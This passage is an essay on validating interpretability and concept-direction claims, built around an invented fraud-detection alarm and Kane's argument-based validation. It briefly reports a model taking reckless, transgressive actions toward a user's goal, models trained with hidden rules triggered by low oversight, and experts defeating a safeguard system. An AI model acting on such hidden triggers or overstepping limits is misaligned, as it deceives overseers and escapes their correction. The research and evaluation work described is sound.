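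In one of their cases, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When an AI agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The misleading names had evidently caused it. The researchers automated this procedure:

1. They sample 30 answers to each prompt and have a language model look for unexpected behaviour.
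2. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
3. They turn the results into claims that a given edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 1,294 such claims about Gemma from the conversation alone, or with one of three tools that read the model's activations. One tool listed active SAE features with their labels, and the other two described activations in sentences. None of them improved the predictions. Across all the settings they tried, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero.

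The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. For one of the tools that write sentences, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

The same experiments gave more positive results as training data. The researchers trained two models to predict, after seeing their own answer, whether an edit would have changed it. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from automated safety audits that were unlike the training prompts, and on a separate test with planted hints. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. In a further test, models learned to predict another model's behaviour as well as they predicted their own, so there is no sign that the gain came from special access to their own internals.

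The prompts are more natural than the fraud team's, but they aren't a random sample of ordinary use. About 91% come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the rest come from datasets of system prompts and tool use. Karvonen and colleagues dropped anything longer than 8,000 characters, which excluded the long inputs on which the Gemini probes failed. They also kept only unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of answers, and later filtered for claims with a concrete cause. Removing the later filters didn't change the main result.

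Earlier studies found that such tools helped uncover habits that researchers had planted in models by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted habits are easier to find because they appear in the activations but not in the prompt. But the tools can fail on planted habits too. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to follow hidden decision rules, such as answering yes if oversight is low and logging is off. The most successful approach used scores based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to each part of the input. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, these scores improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test any gradient methods, so these might still help on natural prompts.

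### Interpretability in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The September card for Mythos 5.1 places analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

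Karvonen and colleagues point out that system cards use interpretability on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. This makes sense, because if an experiment on the prompt could settle the question, nobody would need to read the activations. But researchers then have to infer the tools' accuracy on these questions from questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues say the cards mostly present such findings with caution, and they regard failure on their own test as a bad sign for the harder cases.

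Developers might use methods that change activations, such as steering, but their test excluded these because they come close to running the experiment itself. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to a card's report of what happened when researchers suppressed a feature.

Researchers often defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which one of the tools had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, and in at least 60% of attempts the same cause was among the models' first three guesses. A tool might still help researchers pick the right guess out of the three, but Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this in their main experiment.

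### What logs and public conversations can stand in for

"Real usage" is arguably too vague a standard. Companies keep their logs private, usage changes every month, and no two products have the same users. The fraud team can partly address this by naming a domain, such as messages typed into one company's app in December, and repeating the measurement when the users or the model change. If it can't name a domain, it can still claim that the direction separates the kind of prompts it tested.

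A random sample of logs is good for measuring false alarms, because nearly every message in it is honest, but it contains too few fraud requests to measure missed fraud well. In the invented example, 10,000 random messages would contain about ten fraud requests. If the direction caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The missed requests are all among the 98,906 unflagged messages, which contain just five, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to find each one.

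Reviewers can catch more near misses by reading extra messages that score just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. But well-disguised requests may score as low as honest ones, and even a careful reader may not recognise them as fraud.

People outside Anthropic have to rely on public conversations, which can give roughly the right false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three earlier systems so that each had a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. On Anthropic's traffic, the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The WildChat rate was therefore 1.4 to 2.8 times too high, which is close enough for planning but not for comparing two good systems.

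An average over all traffic can also be far from the rate for a particular group of users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) estimated that Claude Fable 5's safeguards fire on something like 5% of a user's natural queries. This is one person's rough estimate for different safeguards, so it doesn't contradict the 0.05% from the December trial. But a company whose customers are mostly biologists or security engineers should measure the rate on those customers' messages.

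WildChat, a public set, contains large groups of nearly identical prompts sent by automated programs. Karvonen and colleagues kept at most five from each group, which is sensible for collecting varied behaviours. A team estimating how many alarms a service would raise should keep all of these prompts if its own users run such programs, and drop them otherwise.

Logs and public conversations cannot show how people will write once they know an alarm exists. To learn that, researchers have to pay people to try to beat it, and a failed attempt is weak evidence of safety. In the paid trials of Anthropic's previous system, nobody found a method that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside those trials found such methods with substantial effort and automated tools.

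## A validity argument for feature claims

Suppose the fraud team has scored its direction on held-out pairs, compared several templates, edited out some nuisances and labelled some real messages. The results will rarely all support the same conclusion. The team has to decide what the results support together and which missing experiment matters most. Michael Kane developed a method for this problem in educational testing.

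### Kane's method

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that test developers had detailed instructions for running each kind of validity study but hardly any for choosing among them. Of the profession's 25 validity standards published in 1985, 16 dealt with how scores relate to an outside criterion. Kane thought the lack of guidance encouraged developers to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. He compared them to the pilot in an old joke who has lost his radio and compass but is making excellent time because of a strong tail wind. The fraud team would be doing the same thing if it tested another thousand pairs in its usual template.

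Kane's remedy is to write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion. He calls this reasoning the *interpretive argument* and the case for believing it the *validity argument*. In his example, a college gives new students an algebra test, then places those above a cutoff in calculus and the others in a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra required, and that the cutoff is in the right place. It also assumes that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who passed the test would gain little from the course. If the remedial course is useless, the college can't justify the placement even with a perfect test. Kane expected most faults to lie in assumptions like these, which people often leave unstated.

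His later version has four standard inferences, which Cook and Hatala (2016) explain for medical educators in *Validation of educational assessments*. *Scoring* goes from a performance to a recorded score, *generalization* from that score to performance across the whole range of test tasks, *extrapolation* from test performance to real life, and *decision* from real-life performance to an action. Cook and Hatala illustrate the decision inference with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because antigen levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring men already treated for prostate cancer.

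Researchers should test the most doubtful inference first. Let $p_i$ be the probability that inference $i$ holds, given that the earlier ones do. The probability that the whole argument holds is then

$$p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

With the invented values 0.99, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.90, the product is 0.42. Raising the scoring inference from 0.99 to 1 increases the product to 0.43, while raising extrapolation from 0.50 to 0.80 increases it to 0.68. Shepard (2016) considers setting priorities in this way a clear answer to critics who find the modern concept of validity too broad to be practical.

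Kane also distinguishes a *formative* stage, in which developers can still change the test and its interpretation, from a *summative* stage, in which they try to refute the finished version. The outcome is often a narrower claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka make this narrowing an explicit step for machine learning researchers, who restrict the inference after weighing the evidence and then check it again. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, a study of surgical training, limits its claim in this way, concluding that the evidence supports using the scores for feedback during training but doesn't yet justify using them for accreditation.

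### The inferences for a concept direction

The table applies the four inferences to the fraud direction. It has a fifth row because Kane also discussed inferences that explain an observation, and the claim that a model uses a direction is an explanation.

| Inference | Assumption | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The number is the projection the team meant to compute, and the labels are correct | Published code and settings; raters who label without seeing scores | Another reasonable software setting reverses the result |
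| Generalization | Other acceptable items and templates would give nearly the same result | New items, several templates, and chance data put through the same search | The direction works in one template and fails in another |
| Extrapolation | The score goes with fraud in real messages much as it does in the test | A labelled sample of real messages; edits that change only a nuisance | Disguised requests score no higher than honest messages |
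| Decision | Acting on the score does more good than harm | The share of flags that are right, the cost of each kind of error, and a comparison with other methods | A simple word list finds as many requests |
| Explanation | The model uses the direction to produce the behaviour | Interventions on prompts from the claimed domain, with rival directions as controls | A direction for bluntness has the same effect |

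Nuisances fall under extrapolation because they do harm only in messages where either the nuisance or fraud is present without the other. Cook and Hatala also include evidence that a score differs from measures of other things in this inference.

An alarm can do without the explanation, and a researcher who only wants to know why the model refuses can skip the decision.

### What earlier proposals add

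Several groups have proposed standards for interpretability claims. Most of them strengthen one or two of these inferences and leave the others alone.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, focus on what a claim means. They ask researchers to name the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and to place it on a three-rung ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. If a layer's activations predict refusal, for example, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusal, they may say so for the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt.

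In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, researchers judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They coded the claims by their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", and acknowledged that some of these verbs may just be conventional. The figure therefore measures loose wording, not how many findings are wrong.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a component and hold everything else fixed, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. It is harder to decide what should replace the component and whether that change corresponds to a change in the concept.

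They also raise the question of *transport*, which is when a causal effect carries over from one setting to another. If the effect of an intervention depends only on the type of request $z$, the average effect in use is

$$\tau_{\text{use}} = \sum_z P_{\text{use}}(z)\,\tau(z)$$

where $\tau(z)$ is the effect on requests of type $z$ and $P_{\text{use}}(z)$ is their share in real usage. Suppose that removing the fraud direction lowers refusals by 40 percentage points on open requests and by 5 on disguised ones (invented numbers). A test with only open requests gives 40. If one fraud request in ten is open, the effect in use is $0.1 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 5 = 8.5$ points. The formula requires a value of $\tau(z)$ for every type, so a team that tested no disguised requests can't correct its result by reweighting. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future research whether such criteria can predict,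 before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow from econometrics the norm that authors should state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. Authors should also number the strategy's assumptions, give a test for each or a finding that would refute it, and explain how the conclusions change if one fails. For activation patching, the assumptions are that the circuit includes all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the output measure reflects the behaviour. Lin and Liu show why this matters by citing an experiment in which patching what looked like the right direction changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. They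 also warn that if ablating a component has no effect, the model may still represent the concept across many components.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a dedicated section on such assumptions. Eight of them fully or partly treated a success measure, such as faithfulness, as if it established the cause. A larger audit also found no such section in 30 papers, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, which could hardly show whether a paper had one. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, although one person coded it and the sample was hand-picked. The proposal would improve the explanation inference. But none of the assumptions it lists for the four methods concerns the choice of prompts, so a paper that used a single prompt template could meet all five requirements.

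Trott lists five respects in which a finding might carry over to another model: the component has the same function, appears at the same point in training, sits in a similar position, interacts with other components in the same way, or corresponds to a similar region of the weights. He tested two of these in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points, by looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. Strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all of the models, but the position of the heads varied more. The list would help the fraud team when its company changes models. The old vector won't carry over, but the team could claim, and then test, that the same recipe will produce a direction with the same function. The list doesn't cover how prompts may differ.

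*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In its example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which wouldn't. Researchers can only find out which by testing sentences about doctors who aren't men or men who aren't doctors. Lee and colleagues therefore define reproducibility to include new kinds of input, which most definitions don't. They set no rule for how many kinds a study needs or where they should come from. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also requires a mechanistic explanation to be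 falsifiable, and adds that it should trace a continuous causal chain through real parts of the model.

Two other proposals grade the evidence. *The Five Validity Types*, an online framework with no named author or publication, distinguishes construct, measurement, internal, external and interpretive validity. It assigns each circuit claim a tier, from "Proposed" to "Validated", according to which types the evidence covers. This makes it harder to make up for missing evidence of one type with extra evidence of another. The framework's term for the error of drawing general conclusions from one distribution of prompts is "single-prompt generalization". According to the framework, no published paper has reached the top tier, but this judgement is unsigned and should carry little weight by itself.

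The framework requires evidence that a component implements a computation before claiming that the finding extends beyond the tested conditions. That order suits claims about circuits, but it would block the claim that a fraud alarm generalizes if the alarm reads a direction the model never uses, even when the alarm works on real traffic. Kane's method has no fixed order, so a team can start with the inference it doubts most.

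*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes grading claims and includes a checklist for papers that explain a behaviour by a small circuit. A language model reads the written explanation and checks whether it gives explicit evidence for each item. This makes it practical to check many papers, but the check covers only the write-up, so it can't detect a badly chosen set of prompts that is described well.

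### A standard graded by the claim

Each requirement in the standard below comes from the sources in the last column, but none of them proposes the whole list or the grading. The middle columns correspond to the four possible meanings of "this direction represents fraud."

| Requirement | These prompts | This kind | Real usage | Model uses it | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the domain and the selection rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | Freiesleben and Zezulka; Bean and colleagues |
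| Count the excluded items and give the reasons | yes | yes | yes | yes | Pavlou and colleagues |
| Report failed items and failed attempts | yes | yes | yes | yes | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Say in advance which finding would defeat the claim | | yes | yes | yes | Lin and Liu; Lee and colleagues |
| Put chance data through the same search | | yes | yes | yes | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
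| Use several templates and treat them as a sample | | yes | yes | yes | Brennan; Noël |
| Name the plausible nuisances and test each one | | | yes | yes | Campbell and Fiske; Klein |
| Label a sample from the domain of use | | | yes | if the claim covers real usage | Cook and Hatala |
| Intervene, state the causal assumptions and try a rival direction | | | | yes | Joshi and colleagues; Lin and Liu |

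A team whose "kind of prompt" is a single template can test that template alone, as long as it states that limit in the claim. Neither of the claims in the last two columns implies the other, so neither is a stronger version of the other.

The standard has no fixed pass thresholds. Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds in their evaluation framework may lack theoretical grounding. A team can set its thresholds based on the intended use, before it sees the results. Cook and Hatala likewise ask for more and better evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm.

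### The completed argument for the fraud direction

All the results in this example are invented. The company wants to send the highest-scoring 1% of messages to human reviewers. The domain is English messages typed into its app in December. The intended interpretation is that a higher score indicates a more fraudulent purpose.

The team starts with the scoring inference. It publishes its code and tries 12 reasonable software settings, and the AUROC on held-out pairs stays between 0.97 and 0.98. The original direction then fails its first test on a new template, with an AUROC of 0.71 on emails. Because this is still the formative stage, the team can rebuild the direction. It asks people outside the team to write pairs in eight templates and reserves four more templates for the final test.

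Raters disagree about the labels of 36 of the 300 new test pairs, so the team leaves these out of the main result and reports them separately. On the rest, the AUROC is 0.96 for questions, 0.94 for emails, 0.93 for instructions to an assistant and 0.79 for requests framed as fiction. On the 36 disputed pairs, using the majority label, it is 0.66. The team also repeats the whole search with 99 sets of shuffled labels. None does as well as the real labels, so the p-value is 0.01. The direction therefore separates the labels in several kinds of written test, but clearly less well in requests framed as fiction.

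Extrapolation is the most doubtful inference, so the team spends most of its budget testing it. The team scores 100,000 December messages. Reviewers then read the 1,000 highest-scoring messages and a random tenth of the rest, without seeing the scores.

| | Highest-scoring 1,000 | Other 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages read | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Fraud requests found | 60 | 4 |
| Fraud requests estimated | 60 | 40 |

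The alarm would catch an estimated 60 of 100 fraud requests. The estimate of 40 missed requests is based on only four that the reviewers found, all of them disguised. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 102, so the share caught could be from 37% to 85%. The estimate also leaves out any fraud the reviewers failed to recognise.

The team next tests how nuisances affect the score. Making honest messages blunter moves their scores by less than a twentieth of the gap between the classes, but adding crime words moves them by three tenths of the gap. The team had said that it would give up its interpretation if crime words moved the scores by more than a tenth, so it withdraws the interpretation that the score measures fraudulent purpose. It keeps a weaker one, that the score helps to find fraud requests in this app.

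The decision to use the alarm depends partly on how it compares with the alternatives. Of the 1,000 messages the alarm flags, 60 are fraud requests. A list of crime words set to flag the same number of messages finds 35, and a random 1,000 messages would contain about one. At a minute per message, reviewers need about 17 hours to check the alarm's 1,000. Whether the result is worth the money is a value judgement, but the company can now make it knowing these numbers. Refusing flagged messages automatically would be much harder to defend, because 940 of the 1,000 are honest.

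The team also removes the direction from the model's activations, and refusals of openly fraudulent requests fall from 90% to 70%. When the team instead removes a direction for bluntness, built from honest requests, refusals of the same fraudulent requests fall to 72%. Because the two drops are similar, the experiment gives no good reason to attribute the effect to fraud.

The evidence supports the claim that, among English messages typed into this app in December, the highest-scoring 1% contained an estimated 60% of the requests that reviewers could recognise as fraud (95% confidence interval 37% to 85%). The score responds to crime words as well as to fraud, and the alarm misses some disguised requests. The results don't justify refusing requests automatically, using the alarm on another model, or claiming that the model represents fraud along this direction. They also can't show how well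 the alarm will work once users know about it.

### Validity as a causal fact

Borsboom holds that a measure is valid only if a real attribute causes the differences in its scores, so he would object that no argument can make a measure valid. The team changed its argument when it discovered the effect of crime words, but the direction had been responding to those words all along.

Borsboom is right about that, and the standard can be worded to fit his usage, with "justified claims" in place of "valid measures." His account also supports the requirement to edit messages as well as correlate scores with labels, because he holds that correlations are never enough, however large.

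Freiesleben rejects the causal account for tests of what language models can do, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. He considers whether interpretability research could identify such attributes and finds the results so far too fragmentary. This is less of a problem for the fraud alarm, because the attribute belongs to the person who typed the message, and people do have fraudulent purposes that affect what they write. The problem returns when the team says that the model itself has a representation of fraud.

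The causal condition is also easy to satisfy. People who want help with fraud use crime words more often, so differences in purpose cause differences in the output of a program that only counts those words. On a simple reading, the program is a valid measure of fraudulent purpose. Borsboom could answer that it is valid but inaccurate. The company would still need evidence and an argument to establish how inaccurate it is and in which messages.

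In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Gregory Cizek, a researcher in educational measurement, argues that the word *validity* covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it. In the fraud example, the team could be right that the top 1% contains 60% of the fraud requests, and the company could still be wrong to pay for 17 hours of reading.

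### The demand for a theory

A team could fill in every row of the standard without deciding what counts as fraud, such as whether the concept includes aggressive tax avoidance or an inflated product description. Freiesleben makes this criticism of the argument-based account in general, saying that it offers little help in working out what the construct is. He proposes a nomological network as a remedy and notes that Kane himself accepts the need for one when a construct is theoretical.

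The amount of theory the fraud team needs depends on its claim. If the team claims only that the feature works as an alarm, a written policy that raters can apply consistently may be enough, since the company only wants to find the messages its policy forbids. To claim that the model represents fraud, the team would need predictions from a theory of fraud. For example, if fraud is deception for gain, the score should fall when a request keeps the deception but removes the gain, such as a request for help planning a surprise party.

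If such a prediction fails, the direction may be a bad measure or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben knows of no simple way to tell which, but suggests that for language models we should often suspect the benchmark first. Similarly, it seems sensible to suspect the concept direction first, because most concept directions have been tested far less than the ordinary meaning of "fraud".

### Exploration, checklists and cost

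Exploratory research would suffer if every new feature needed a labelled sample of traffic. Barez and colleagues warn that testing all five dimensions of their own framework could take too many resources in large studies. The grading limits this work by letting a researcher who has found a promising direction on 50 prompts publish the prompts, exclusions and failures, and claim only that the direction separates those prompts. Later studies can test the remaining inferences, since, as Cook and Hatala point out, a single study is unlikely to provide all the evidence for a decision.

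Academic researchers still have some difficulty supporting the third claim because they rarely have access to a company's logs. They can limit the claim to a public collection of conversations and name the collection.

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others took a pragmatic view in 2025, proposing to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen proxy tasks that bear on an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the goal. In Kane's terms, going from the proxy to the goal is an extrapolation, and choosing the proxy well is part of defending that extrapolation.

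Authors can also complete checklists as a formality. Lin and Liu expect some to write empty boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish it from real assumptions and tests. But the templates they supply for methods sections could make boilerplate easier to produce. The history of educational testing isn't encouraging. Kane quotes Messick's remark that a pessimist might see "blatant hypocrisy" in testers who professed a unified view of validity but relied on a few convenient kinds of evidence. Cook and Hatala cite a 2013 review of more than 400 studies of simulation-based assessments, which found serious and frequent shortcomings in the evidence.

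A requirement to report a number is harder to satisfy with empty phrases. A team can write about "potential limitations" without learning anything, but it has to run its excluded pairs to report the AUROC on them. It also helps if someone outside the team chooses some of the test pairs. In the example, outsiders wrote the new pairs, so the team couldn't unconsciously keep to wordings that worked well for its direction.

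### Methods made for people

Psychologists developed these methods for human test takers, and Freiesleben asks how far they suit models. He is mainly concerned with theories of intelligence. To test a model's reasoning against such a theory, researchers must assume that reasoning relates to memory and other abilities in the model as it does in people. He still recommends starting from the human theory, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense, and then revising the theory where models differ.

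Most of the standard does not depend on assumptions about minds. Researchers calculate a variance component from a table of scores in the same way whether the rows are pupils or prompts, and selection bias follows from the arithmetic of averages. Some studies are easier with models than with people. Freiesleben notes that psychologists struggle to give the same people many different tests, whereas researchers can run many benchmarks on one model. They can also give a model two versions of a prompt without the first affecting its answer to the second.

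The methods fit less well when researchers treat models as a sample. Trott points out that no clear principles define a representative sample of language models. A generalizability coefficient for four models from one family therefore describes an undefined population.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that researchers who start from human concepts may project them onto structure for which people have no words. Researchers can use the standard to reject a wrong label, but not to find the right one. Trott finds promising candidates in components whose function doesn't depend on a human concept, such as induction heads. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the token that followed it. Researchers can test that description on any text with repeated tokens, without needing raters to decide which tokens are repeated.
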